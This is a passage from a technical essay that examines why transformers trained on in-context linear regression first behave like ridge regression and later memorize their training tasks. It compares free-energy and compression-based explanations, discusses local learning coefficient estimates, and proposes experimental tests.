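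The spikes fit this reading well. They occur near the switch, before the late decline, and they point upward, as a move from a simple early ridge to a more complex early dMMSE would predict. This reading might also help explain the plateau above 32 tasks. If networks simplify after they memorize, their final LLCs could level off even though the LLC at the switch kept growing with M. That growth would again help explain why the critical time increases as much as it does. Nobody has tested this, and the weak spikes at higher M give no evidence for it.

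The alternative weakens the best result of the end-of-training test, that the LLCs of the final solutions cross near the onset of transience. If the final solutions do not determine the switch, this crossing supports the explanation only indirectly. It is still evidence if the early versions of ridge and dMMSE rank in the same order as the final ones, but that is a further assumption.

Carroll and colleagues say there is no obvious way to find these intermediate solutions and measure their LLCs. One could take a network at its critical time, continue training it on fresh Gaussian tasks so that memorizing no longer lowers the loss, and estimate the LLC once the loss settles. This would give a ridge value from the right part of training, as long as the weights did not collapse first.

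Both readings share a more basic uncertainty about what the networks compute. The networks match ridge and dMMSE in average loss and in their predictions on sampled sequences, mostly from tasks they trained on. Carroll and colleagues note that this does not establish how a network would respond to every possible input or what computation it performs, and they suggest examining the networks' internal mechanisms to find out. Until someone does, "the LLC of dMMSE" means the LLC of a network that behaves approximately like dMMSE.

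### Retrospective evidence

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers already knew that networks could reach ridge and then leave it when Carroll and colleagues proposed their explanation and measured the LLCs. Nobody has used the LLC to forecast a switch. The measurements did, however, test a consequence of the theory that the loss curves alone did not settle.

Explaining the stages after the fact leaves even more room for a favourable reading. Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries from the LLC curve, then looked for changes that coincided with them, using a range of measures designed for each setting. Most of the stages lined up with clear changes. Where they found none, as in LR5, they allowed that their measures might have missed something. This is a sensible way to explore a new tool but a poor way to refute the idea, because a stage with no visible change can always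 have an undiscovered one. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave to future work whether changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour or merely accompany them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The LLC results meet the standard of reproducibility better than that of falsifiability. The stages recur across seeds, and the pattern of final LLCs recurs across four network sizes. However, the main results on transient ridge come from one seed, and everyone on Carroll's team had also worked on the earlier study of stages, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

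A prospective test seems feasible. Researchers could estimate losses and LLCs for a few values of M, then predict at which other values the network will visit ridge and in what order the critical times will fall, before training the remaining networks. They could do the same for a different input dimension or noise level, where the memorizing solution should become more complex than ridge at a different M. Carroll and colleagues report that estimating the LLC throughout a run took about one hour on a specialized AI processor, compared with three or four hours for the training itself, so the estimates would add only modestly to the computing time. Predicting the critical times themselves would be harder, since the LLCs measured so far predict a much smaller delay between 32 and 128 tasks than the one observed.

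## Where gradient training departs from Bayesian selection

Watanabe's formula describes how a posterior distributes its probability after n examples, but the transformers that move from ridge to dMMSE have no posterior. Adam updates a single parameter vector in small steps using only the local slope of the loss, so it cannot compare the volumes of two distant regions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes singular learning theory as exact for Bayesian learning, "not directly for stochastic gradient descent".

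Researchers mostly work around this gap by modeling training as idealized Bayesian learning, deriving predictions from singular learning theory, and testing them on networks trained in the ordinary way. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) sets out this approach explicitly. A successful prediction supports the analogy in that setting, but it doesn't explain why an optimizer should behave like a posterior or how much training corresponds to one Bayesian example.

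### Dynamic internal model selection

Carroll and colleagues suggest that some unknown principle, mainly involving the loss and the LLC, shapes the loss landscape and so influences the path of training. They call this principle "dynamic internal model selection". "Dynamic" refers to nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems that change over time, where it is well established that degeneracy at a critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) affects nearby paths.

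A model with one parameter can show such an effect. Under continuous gradient descent on the loss w², the distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially with time t. On w⁴, the parameter obeys dw/dt = −4w³, so the distance shrinks only as 1/√(8t). Training therefore converges more slowly on w⁴, whose minimum has the lower LLC. But this slowdown depends only on the slope near one minimum, whereas Bayesian selection compares the total probability around two minima.

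Carroll and colleagues say that the precise form of the principle, and the roles of loss and LLC in it, remain to be determined. They also treat the persistence of ridge at high task diversity as a possible sign that training does not follow the posterior.

### Polygons under gradient descent

Chen and colleagues both sampled the posterior of a six-input network, whose solutions are polygons, and trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, so the two methods can be compared directly. In one experiment, they trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes. They started close to a square, which represents only four of the inputs, so that the runs would pass through solutions with high loss. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from parameters sampled from the posterior at n = 100.

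In both experiments the loss plateaued at values that matched solutions Chen and colleagues had worked out by hand. When a run dropped from one plateau to the next, its estimated LLC jumped. Such drops were uncommon from the square. Seven of 30 random seeds produced one, and an appendix shows all seven runs.

They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis from this pattern: whenever gradient training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They do not claim the converse, because gradient training may fail to make a move that the posterior makes if the two regions lie far apart or have a barrier of high loss between them. In their example, the posterior moved from pentagon to hexagon by about 700 examples, but they observed no run in which gradient training on 1,000 examples did the same.

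According to the free energy formula, six of the eight training transitions checked have a Bayesian counterpart. For the other two, the Bayesian transition would occur at such a small sample size n that the formula's constant terms determine whether it happens.

The test is easy to pass, though, as one of those six moves shows. It goes from the pentagon to a variant that outputs a fixed value for the input it ignores. The variant has a loss of 0.0618 and an LLC of 8.5. According to the formula, with the constants that Chen and colleagues use, the variant overtakes the pentagon at about n = 1,600. By then the hexagon, which has the same LLC as the variant and a lower loss, has a free energy about 19 lower than either, so the pentagon and its variant together hold roughly one part in 100 million of the probability. This still counts as a transition, because the hypothesis requires only that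 two regions swap ranks, however little probability they hold. And at n = 1,000, the size of the actual training set, the formula still ranks the pentagon above the variant.

These runs also separate training time from sample size, because they reused the same 1,000 examples throughout. The posterior for their data never changed, yet the networks kept moving to more complex solutions. If training time acts like n, it must do so without new data, perhaps by gradually increasing the weight of the existing examples.

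### Mice, cheese and skipped stages

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. They proved a free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. They used it to predict that training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and that the LLC would rise at each move.

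Their test used a deep convolutional network that steers a mouse towards cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is in a random cell. Training tended to stall at two simpler policies before it reached the best one:

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
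| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimates come from 25 networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that gave the largest share of runs with both transitions, so the table does not show how common the pattern is in general. Still, they measured each policy's LLC while the networks were following that policy. Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC throughout training, but they used fully trained networks for their main comparison of ridge with dMMSE.

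With other settings, the middle policy sometimes disappeared. Changing how often the cheese is in the corner, or how steeply the reward falls with delay, changes the regret of each policy, so a Bayesian account can allow for a skipped stage. One combination of settings is harder to explain this way, because some runs visited the middle policy and others skipped it. Those runs had the same expected regret and the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from the random starting parameters or the random episodes. Neither the regret term nor the LLC term depends on where training starts.

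Elliott and colleagues suggest counting each episode seen in training as one Bayesian sample. They say the precise relationship between their posterior and gradient training is an open problem.

### Copy heads and the end points of training

The closest numerical agreement between a posterior and Adam comes from a simpler task, in which each position in a sequence must copy the token just before it. Attention heads that do this are called copy heads, and language models use them as a first step in in-context learning. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculated the posterior for a one-layer network that has to learn this task. They integrated out the other weights and reduced the head's attention pattern to two numbers, one for attending equally to every position and one for attending to the previous position.

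With few training sequences, the most probable pattern under standard softmax attention is close to uniform. The copying pattern is a separate peak of the posterior. At about 300 sequences it becomes the higher peak, so the most probable pattern jumps from near-uniform attention to copying. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, uniform attention grows continuously from zero and then changes smoothly to copying.

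Lavie and colleagues then trained networks with Adam and sampled others with SGLD, using training sets of many sizes. Both groups of networks closely matched the calculated values. With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the best solution. With linear attention, training could end in a local minimum. They trained several of these networks for each training set size and reported the ones that reached the global minimum. The agreement for linear attention therefore holds only among runs selected for having found the Bayesian answer.

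Separate networks were trained for each training set size, so the jump at 300 sequences is a difference between finished networks, whereas transient ridge is a change within one run. The plotted training paths of the linear-attention networks did not follow the slope of the calculated landscape, because Adam updates individual weights rather than the attention pattern as a whole. A matching experiment for in-context regression would train separate transformers to convergence on fixed sets of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sequences from the same 64 tasks. If the final solution changed from ridge to dMMSE as the sets grew, that would be evidence that sample size determines which solution is selected.

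The tradeoff in the copy task also differs in kind. In the limit that Lavie and colleagues study, finding the peak of the posterior amounts to gradient descent with weight decay, so the tradeoff is between good fit and a penalty on large weights. In singular learning theory, the λ log n term comes from the volume of good parameters around a solution. The regression transformers had no weight decay, and an optimizer that reliably finds the highest peak might still be unaffected by that volume.

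### Counting each training sequence as a sample

The settings Carroll and colleagues published are enough for a rough numerical test on transient ridge, though they do not make this calculation themselves. The network trained on 64 tasks reached its critical time at step 9,200, after 9,200 × 1,024 ≈ 9.4 million sequences. If each sequence counts as one sample and the odds are even at that point, the crossover formula requires the LLC gap to be n / log n ≈ 587,000 times the loss gap.

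Carroll and colleagues plot the loss gap but do not state its value. A rough calculation from the two ideal predictors gives about 1.5 for 64 tasks.

| Quantity at M = 64 | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Sequences seen by the critical time | 9.4 million |
| n / log n | 587,000 |
| Loss gap between ridge and dMMSE | 1.5 |
| LLC gap needed for even odds | 900,000 |
| Largest LLC the network could have | 1.3 million |
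| LLC estimate at which sampled networks do no better than predicting zero | 244 |

The last row follows from the estimator's settings, which multiply the average rise in loss by nβ = 30. A network that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 8.125, the average squared length of a task (8) plus the noise (0.125). An estimate above 30 × 8.125 ≈ 244 would therefore mean that the sampled networks did worse on average than a network that always predicts zero.

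An LLC gap of 900,000 is mathematically possible but hard to believe. The 64 tasks consist of only 512 numbers, and a crude count of 1/2 per stored number gives 256. With the proper log-likelihood, which multiplies the loss gap by 64, the required LLC gap is more than 40 times the largest LLC the network could have.

Run in the other direction, the calculation gives even odds at about 1,150 sequences for an LLC gap of 244 and a loss gap of 1.5. Training reaches that count during its second step. One Bayesian sample would then have to correspond to roughly 8,000 training sequences. With the factor of 64 included, the two leading terms do not favour ridge at any n.

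Two things could weaken this result. The estimates at nβ = 30 describe a wide neighbourhood, and the true LLCs could be much larger. The learning rate was still warming up at step 9,200, and weighting each step by its learning rate reduces the required LLC gap about ninefold. Neither seems likely to explain a discrepancy this large on its own.

The critical time also marks a turning point in the out-of-distribution loss, which may not be when the ridge and dMMSE regions have equal posterior probability. In a posterior, the two times would nearly coincide, because with a loss gap of 1.5 the probability of the ridge region would fall from 99% to 1% within about seven sequences. The transformer takes thousands of steps to change, so the point of equal probability could come well before or well after its turning point. If it comes after, the required LLC gap is even larger. If it comes long before,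 the network was still approaching ridge when the posterior already favoured dMMSE, and the optimizer's speed, which the formula leaves out, determined when the network turned.

So the formula can give the right order of solutions, but it gives the wrong timing if n is the number of sequences seen. Predicting the timing would require a rule for converting training steps into samples, derived independently of the critical times it is meant to explain.

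### Is ridge a local minimum?

Chen and colleagues proved that their polygons are critical points of the expected loss, but a short calculation shows that exact ridge at finite M is generally not a critical point.

At the first position in a sequence, ridge predicts zero and dMMSE predicts t̄·x, where t̄ is the average of the M training tasks. Suppose the network predicts s·t̄·x instead. Its expected squared error at that position is a constant plus

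(1 − s)²·|t̄|².

At s = 0, which is ridge, the slope of the loss is −2|t̄|². For 64 Gaussian tasks, |t̄|² averages 8/64 = 0.125, so the slope is negative. If the parameters can smoothly increase s slightly from 0, gradient training can lower the loss by moving away from exact ridge.

This doesn't necessarily refute the explanation. A nearby parameter that accounts for the mean and spread of the task list could be a local minimum, and it would still behave almost exactly like ridge. Turnbull and Simon's tasks have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, so neither of these simple corrections applies, yet their transformers still approached ridge first. But dMMSE also differs from ridge in finer ways, and any of those differences might create another direction in which the loss decreases.

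Watanabe's expansion is sensitive to such routes when n is large. Suppose the region around ridge contains parameters whose loss is just 0.00001 lower than ridge's. With 9.4 million samples, their likelihood would be e⁹⁴ times ridge's. The region's free energy would then depend on those parameters, and the LLC at ridge would no longer describe it.

Gradient descent slows near saddle points as well as minima, so a plateau in training does not show that the model has reached a minimum. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still decreases in some direction. In the deep linear networks that Chen and colleagues review, all local minima are global, and gradient descent appears to move from one saddle point to another with lower loss and higher complexity. This sequence looks like Bayesian selection even though the intermediate solutions are not minima.

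Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that checkpoints from the middle of training may not be local minima. Their networks trained on 362 or more tasks did settle near ridge, which is some evidence of a minimum there, or at least a very gentle slope. One could test for a minimum at 64 tasks by restarting training from the critical time with much larger batches and a lower learning rate to reduce random noise. If the network then settled near ridge, there would probably be a minimum there, and noise would explain why the original run escaped it. If the network kept moving steadily towards dMMSE, there would probably be no minimum near ridge.

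Even at a true local minimum, the expansion needs the finite-variance condition, which ridge does not automatically satisfy. Elliott and colleagues face the same issue with their intermediate policies. They note that a version of the formula using the expected regret, with no random sample, holds at every local minimum without this condition. The local-minimum requirement is therefore more basic than the finite-variance condition.

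### Constant terms at small n

The comparison of ridge and dMMSE also assumes that the lower-order terms cancel. Let a be the loss gap, b the LLC gap, and c the difference between the constant terms, positive when it favours ridge. The odds are even when

a·n = b·log n + c.

Chen and colleagues divide by log n, which shows that the constant acts like adding c / log n to the LLC gap. This term shrinks slowly as n grows. For the pentagon and the hexagon, it adds about 0.4 to the LLC gap of 1.5 near the crossover.

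For a transformer the constants could be much larger, because the prior contributes a term for every weight. Under the standard Gaussian prior that Chen and colleagues used, a difference of 0.001 in the average squared weight, across 2.65 million weights, changes the free energy by about 1,300. At n = 1,150, an LLC gap of 244 gives a complexity term of about 1,700. A small difference in weight size could therefore cancel most of the complexity term or nearly double it, depending on which solution has the larger weights.

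The choice of prior is also unclear. The regression transformers started from one random draw and were trained without weight decay, so nothing in the procedure specifies a prior over parameters. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior around two solutions can delay a Bayesian transition or eliminate it. Carroll and colleagues call the cancellation of lower-order terms a simplifying assumption and say that these terms matter most at low n. If the LLC gap is a few hundred, the crossover falls at low n.

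### Transitions that lower complexity

Grokking lowers complexity. The loss and LLC terms cannot explain this drop, but the constants can in principle produce one. Suppose the two solutions have equal loss, the general solution's LLC is lower by b, and the constants favour the memorizing solution by c. The two solutions are then equally probable when log n = c/b. If c is 100 and b is 10, the posterior switches to the general solution at n = e¹⁰, about 22,000.

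Bayesian selection would explain grokking as the data set grows. But networks also grok when trained repeatedly on one fixed data set. The posterior doesn't change during these runs, so the delay has to come from how the optimizer moves through parameter space.

Complexity can fall during training even when behaviour barely changes. In every run of the cheese experiment, the LLC estimate declined gradually after the network reached the best policy. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same solution. The weight collapse in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer looks similar, although the loss also fell slightly. A posterior already favours the most degenerate parameters among those that fit the true distribution equally well, without such a search. *Math for AI safety* notes that these parameters' share of the probability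 grows with n.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for the drift. It analyses SGLD moving among parameters that all have zero loss on a fixed sample. The noise pulls the parameters towards more singular regions, and the pull becomes extremely strong near them. This is the closest anyone has come to deriving simplicity bias from the motion of an optimizer. But the analysis only covers movement between solutions with equal loss, and ridge and dMMSE have different losses. The regression transformers also never reach zero loss, because the labels are noisy and each batch is new. The paper leaves open whether a similar effect guides ordinary stochastic gradient descent among parameters that are only close to optimal.

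## A version of the tradeoff that measures complexity by compression

The free energy formula gets the timing of transient ridge wrong if each training sequence counts as one Bayesian sample, and nobody can calculate an LLC for ridge or dMMSE from their formulas alone. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid both problems with a different model of the same tradeoff. In their model, evidence builds up more slowly than training steps, and a predictor's complexity is the compressed size of a computer program that implements it. The model can predict a transformer's outputs through most of training without access to its weights, but it needs three fitted parameters.

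The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best adaptation to a task under stated constraints. Here the constraints are that neural networks learn slowly from data and favour simple solutions.

### A weighted average of two predictors

After N training steps on M tasks, the model's prediction is

p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction),

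where p is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor. In regression, the memorizing predictor is dMMSE and the generalizing predictor is ridge. Bayesian inference therefore enters twice. Each predictor averages over tasks using the examples in the context, and p weighs the two predictors using the training data.

In the worked example with tasks +1 and −1, dMMSE predicted 1.00 and ridge predicted 0.53. A network with p = 0.25 would predict 0.65. A network partway through the switch therefore blends the two predictions, whereas in internal model selection, the network moves from one region of parameter space to another.

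### The log-odds from two assumptions

To find p, Wurgaft and colleagues make an assumption about each part of Bayes' rule.

- **Evidence.** The training loss falls as a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α, as it does in many large networks.
- **Prior.** The prior probability of a predictor Q is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes Q. The exponent β converts program length into the cost of implementing Q in a transformer.

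If an ideal learner had seen N_eff samples, the log posterior of Q would be, up to a constant,

−N_eff·L_Q − K(Q)^β·log 2,

where L_Q is the predictor's average loss on the training distribution. Subtracting the generalizing predictor's value from the memorizing predictor's gives the log-odds in favour of memorizing:

η = N_eff·ΔL − ΔK^β.

ΔL is the loss gap, and ΔK^β is log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the program lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The probability p is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

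The power law supplies N_eff. Adding up the excess loss A/n^α over the first N steps gives approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), for α below 1. Wurgaft and colleagues divide this sum by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update and collect the constants into γ, so that N_eff = γN^(1−α) and

η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β.

If α = 0.5, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence.

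This step of the derivation is loose because the divisor is the predictor's own average loss, L_Q, yet the result depends on treating γ as one constant for both predictors. If each predictor had its own divisor, N_eff·L_Q would be the same for both and the loss gap would disappear from the formula. So N^(1−α) is better seen as an assumption about how slowly evidence accumulates than as a consequence of scaling laws.

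No algorithm can compute the shortest program length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it. They compress the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored numbers it needs, using four standard compression programs and keep the smallest result. Ridge needs only code, while dMMSE also needs its list of M tasks. Because the random numbers in that list hardly compress, dMMSE's compressed size grows roughly in proportion to M.

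The exponent β has a large effect on the prior odds. Suppose the code for either predictor takes 3,000 bits and each stored task adds 256. With 64 tasks, dMMSE is then 16,384 bits longer than ridge. If β were 1, the prior odds against dMMSE would be 2^16,384 to 1, too large for any realistic amount of training to overcome given how slowly the model assumes evidence accumulates. With β = 0.3, ΔK^β is about 5.7 and the odds are only about 300 to 1.

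### Time to transience

The two predictors are equally probable when η = 0. Solving for N gives what Wurgaft and colleagues call the time to transience:

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2. If the quantity in brackets is 100, the switch comes at step 10,000, and if it is 200, at step 40,000. Doubling the ratio of complexity to loss therefore quadruples the time to transience. The same doubling would multiply the time by 2 with α = 0 and by 16 with α = 0.75.

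The critical time is when the network starts to become less like ridge. The time to transience comes later, when the network is as close to dMMSE as to ridge.

Adding tasks delays the switch by lengthening the stored list and shrinking the loss gap. In the illustration, going from 64 to 128 tasks raises ΔK^β from 5.7 to 8.4 and lowers the loss gap from about 1.5 to 1.4. Together, these changes delay the switch by a factor of about 2.5 when α = 0.5, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

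The formula also allows for a slow switch. With ΔK^β = 5.7 and α = 0.5, p rises from 10% to 90% between about 0.4 and 1.9 times N*. This is much closer to the gradual drift of trained transformers than the switch in the free energy formula, which can happen within a handful of sequences.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, urn and classification tasks. In the urn task, the generalizing predictor counts the balls of each colour and adds one to every count, while the memorizing predictor compares the counts with a stored list of urns. In classification, the generalizing predictor copies the label from a similar item in the context, while the memorizing predictor looks up the label in a stored list.

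They trained small transformers, with an internal width of 64, for 100,000 steps at 11 values of M. The checkpoints from these 11 runs form a map of behaviour against training time and task diversity. For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs on 80% of the combinations of N and M and held back the other 20% for testing. Varying the context length, the number of dimensions and the network's width gave 72 maps.

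| Setting | Match to the transformer's predictions (mean over maps) | Correlation of p with measured relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² = 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement = 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation = 0.97 | 0.99 |

Relative distance runs from 0, where a network's predictions match the generalizing predictor, to 1, where they match the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the parameters to this measure, so the last column is a useful check. However, most networks in a map lie near 0 or 1, so a formula that puts the boundary in the right place will score well even if it describes the switch itself poorly.

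They also removed each parameter in turn, and the fit got worse every time. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily. Without α, it predicted memorization much too early. These comparisons support the assumptions that evidence accumulates slowly and that the complexity penalty is softened, but they do not show that this formula fits better than one whose complexity penalty grows as log n.

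Transformers with wider feedforward layers, which process each position separately, memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. It makes sense that a long list of tasks would be easier for a larger network to store. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that widening a small transformer raised its task diversity threshold. But the formula does not predict the fall in β, because Wurgaft and colleagues fit β separately at each width.

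To test the predicted time to transience, they trained networks on the urn task for much longer, up to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. The time grew faster than linearly with M, as predicted, but the last two observed points departed from the curve because the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicts.

The formula is also inaccurate about where training ends. If memorizing has the lower loss, p should eventually reach 1, but at a constant learning rate it often levelled off below 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs. In regression, it worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but not 5,000. Neither the loss gap nor the program length depends on the warm-up, so the optimizer affected the outcome here in a way the formula leaves out.

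The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training either, when a network resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude this period using a cutoff they chose by inspection. They also fit the model only to sequences from training tasks, and leave extending it to new tasks for later work.

### Comparison with the free energy formula

In the free energy formula, a is the gap in loss between dMMSE and ridge, and b is the gap in their LLCs.

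| | Free energy | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for memorizing | a·n | γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL |
| Complexity cost | b·log n | ΔK^β, fixed |
| Even odds | n / log n = b/a | N = [ΔK^β / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)) |
| Effect of doubling the complexity-to-loss ratio | Slightly more than doubles the time | Quadruples the time if α = 0.5 |
| When ridge's advantage is greatest | n = b/a | The start of training |

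The two derivations measure complexity differently because they count different parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues add up the prior probability of all parameters that compute a predictor exactly, and this total does not depend on the data. The free energy derivation also counts parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and the volume of this larger set shrinks as n grows. All of the complexity in the compression formula is therefore in a constant term, which is one of the kinds of terms that Carroll and colleagues assume cancel.

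Over the relevant part of training, from 10,000 to 1 million examples, log n rises only from 9.2 to 13.8, and α has a larger effect on the timing. One could test this effect by measuring the time to transience at many values of M and plotting it against the complexity-to-loss ratio on logarithmic axes. The free energy formula gives a slope of about 1.1, and the compression formula with α = 0.5 gives a slope of 2. The test would need an α estimated from the loss curves, because an α fitted to the switching times would match them automatically.

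The critical times measured by Carroll and colleagues rose as the number of tasks increased from 32 to 128. For the free energy formula to reproduce this rise, the LLC gap would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5, although the estimated LLC of dMMSE stayed flat over this range. For the compression formula with α = 0.5, the complexity gap would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.8. The comparison is rough because the critical time is not the point of even odds and the learning rate was still rising.

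However, a steep slope would not show that program length is the right measure of complexity, because the free energy formula would give a steep slope too if its n also grew as N^(1−α). Distinguishing a fixed complexity penalty from one that grows as log n requires measurements from early in a single run. Ridge's advantage over dMMSE increases until n = b/a and then declines under the free energy formula, but declines from the first step under the compression formula.

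That measurement would be difficult because early networks may not yet resemble either predictor, and because large changes in the log-odds barely affect the outputs when p is close to zero. Constant terms in the free energy could also hide the initial rise.

### Program length and network cost

Wurgaft and colleagues object that the LLC explanation is only qualitative. Carroll and colleagues had no LLC for the ideal predictors, so they could not calculate a crossover to compare with the observed one.

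Program length can be estimated at any M, but it may be the wrong measure of complexity for a transformer. A program can compute ridge with a single library call to invert a matrix, whereas a transformer has to build that calculation out of attention and feedforward layers. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude the numerical library from the compressed size, so the call adds almost nothing to it. They assume a simple relation between program length and complexity for a transformer, and describe this assumption as a crucial limitation.

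Their own results show the problem in three classification conditions with 16 dimensions. At low task diversity, the two predictors had similar losses and similar compressed sizes, so the formula did not strongly favour either, but the transformers strongly favoured memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these conditions, which restored a good fit but still gave memorizing too little weight at some values of M. Evidently, storing a few items is much easier for a transformer than learning to copy from the context, even when the programs are equally long.

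Because the LLC depends on the architecture, it can in principle reflect that difference. The difference also matters for regression on very few tasks, where Carroll and colleagues attribute direct memorization to dMMSE's lower LLC. Measured by program length, dMMSE need not be simpler than ridge even with two tasks, so the compression formula can explain fast memorization only by the large loss gap.

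### The local learning coefficient as a code length

Compression and the LLC are more closely related in theory than this disagreement suggests. Under the minimum description length principle, a model is better if it lets someone transmit the data in fewer bits. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model, then the data encoded using that model. A more precise description of the model takes more bits but shortens the encoded data.

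Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend this principle to singular models. Their code gives a short description to any distribution that a large volume of parameters can approximate. If a fraction V of the parameter space comes within a tolerance ε of the distribution, the description has length log(1/V). Since V shrinks roughly as ε^λ, the length is about λ·log(1/ε). The best tolerance for n examples is proportional to 1/n, because finer precision than that costs more than it saves. The total excess over an ideal code that already knows the true distribution is therefore

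λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term,

with m the multiplicity. The two leading complexity terms are the same as in Watanabe's expansion.

So the LLC also measures description length, but the description is written in the network's parameters rather than in Python. The theorem assumes the network can reproduce the true distribution exactly, so it does not cover ridge regression at finite M.

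A less formal version of the argument applies to quantization, which compresses a network by rounding each parameter to one of a limited number of levels. Suppose a network has d parameters and the spacing between levels is h. Each rounded setting then stands for a cell of volume about h^d. If that cell has to fit among the parameters whose excess loss is below ε, then h^d can be at most about ε^λ, and each parameter needs roughly

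(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits.

A network with a higher LLC should therefore need finer rounding. This is only a heuristic, because a cell can have a small enough volume but the wrong shape to fit.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. In models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. In each model, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98, though they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

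The agreement is encouraging for LLC estimates in large transformers, where the true values are unknown, but it is weaker evidence than one would infer from the R². In most of the models both quantities rose steadily during training, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. The formula also makes the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, linear in the LLC. Other compression methods gave less regular results. When the experimenters replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising.

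The same method could help explain why dMMSE's estimated LLC plateaus above 32 tasks. Quantizing the regression transformers would show whether networks trained on 64 or 128 tasks need finer rounding than those trained on 32. If they do, the memorizing solution is still becoming more complex and the LLC estimates don't reflect the increase.

### Occam's razor applied to the context

Another argument about description length concerns a different kind of simplicity. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, start from prequential coding, which compresses a list by encoding each item with a model fitted to the items before it. An item costs −log of the probability that the model gave it, so the whole list costs

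−Σ log p(next item | earlier items).

This is the loss that sequence models minimize when they learn to predict the next item. A learner achieves a short code only if it predicts well after few examples, which requires inferring simple models that don't overfit. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-item training rewards both a good fit and simplicity.

An experiment tested this by comparing a transformer trained in the usual way with one trained to predict labels for points already in its context, which rewards fit alone. The usual training gave lower error on new points when the context was short, and the gap closed as the context grew. With 15 noisy examples of a linear or cubic function, the transformer trained for fit alone inferred unnecessary high-order terms.

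Simplicity here is a property of the model inferred from one context, such as a regression vector, not of the network that infers it. This limits what the argument can explain about transient ridge. dMMSE has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, so it also gives the shortest average code for training sequences. Prequential code length alone therefore favours dMMSE at every M.

Ridge gains an advantage only when the total code length includes the description of the learner. Elmoznino and colleagues include it in their bound on the total description length, and they argue that training on many tasks keeps it short by preventing the learner from memorizing a single data set. For N sequences, the total is N times the average code length plus one description of the learner. Memorizing gives a shorter total once N exceeds the difference in description length divided by the difference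 in loss. This is the compression formula with β = 1 and evidence proportional to N.

Elmoznino and colleagues prefer the compression view to a Bayesian one because nobody specifies a network's prior in advance, so it is possible to choose a prior afterwards that explains almost any result. This objection partly applies to a formula that adjusts β to fit the data. They tentatively explain ridge-like behaviour at high task diversity by suggesting that the network may lack the capacity to encode so many tasks and may learn a simpler, broader approximation instead.

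## Why ridge persists when there are many training tasks

The free energy formula predicts that dMMSE must eventually replace ridge for any finite number of training tasks M. Yet the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge until training ended, as did the networks above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in 2023. These networks might still switch with longer training, but if each sequence counts as one sample, the formula predicts that the crossover for 362 tasks comes by about halfway through the run.

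Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations: too little capacity, too little training, a loss of plasticity, and a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference. They reach no firm conclusion.

### Too little capacity

A memorizing solution can replace ridge only if the network can implement it well enough to get a lower loss. A network of fixed size cannot do this once the number of training tasks, M, is large enough. Ridge would then persist without contradicting the theory, because the posterior assigns probability only to functions the network can compute.

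Limited capacity could explain the threshold in Carroll and colleagues' main network only if the network ran out of capacity at about 256 tasks. They don't rule this out, but 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters. Their smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so size seems to matter somewhat. But the narrowest had a quarter of the width, and therefore about a sixteenth of the parameters, so a limit on storage should have lowered its threshold much more.

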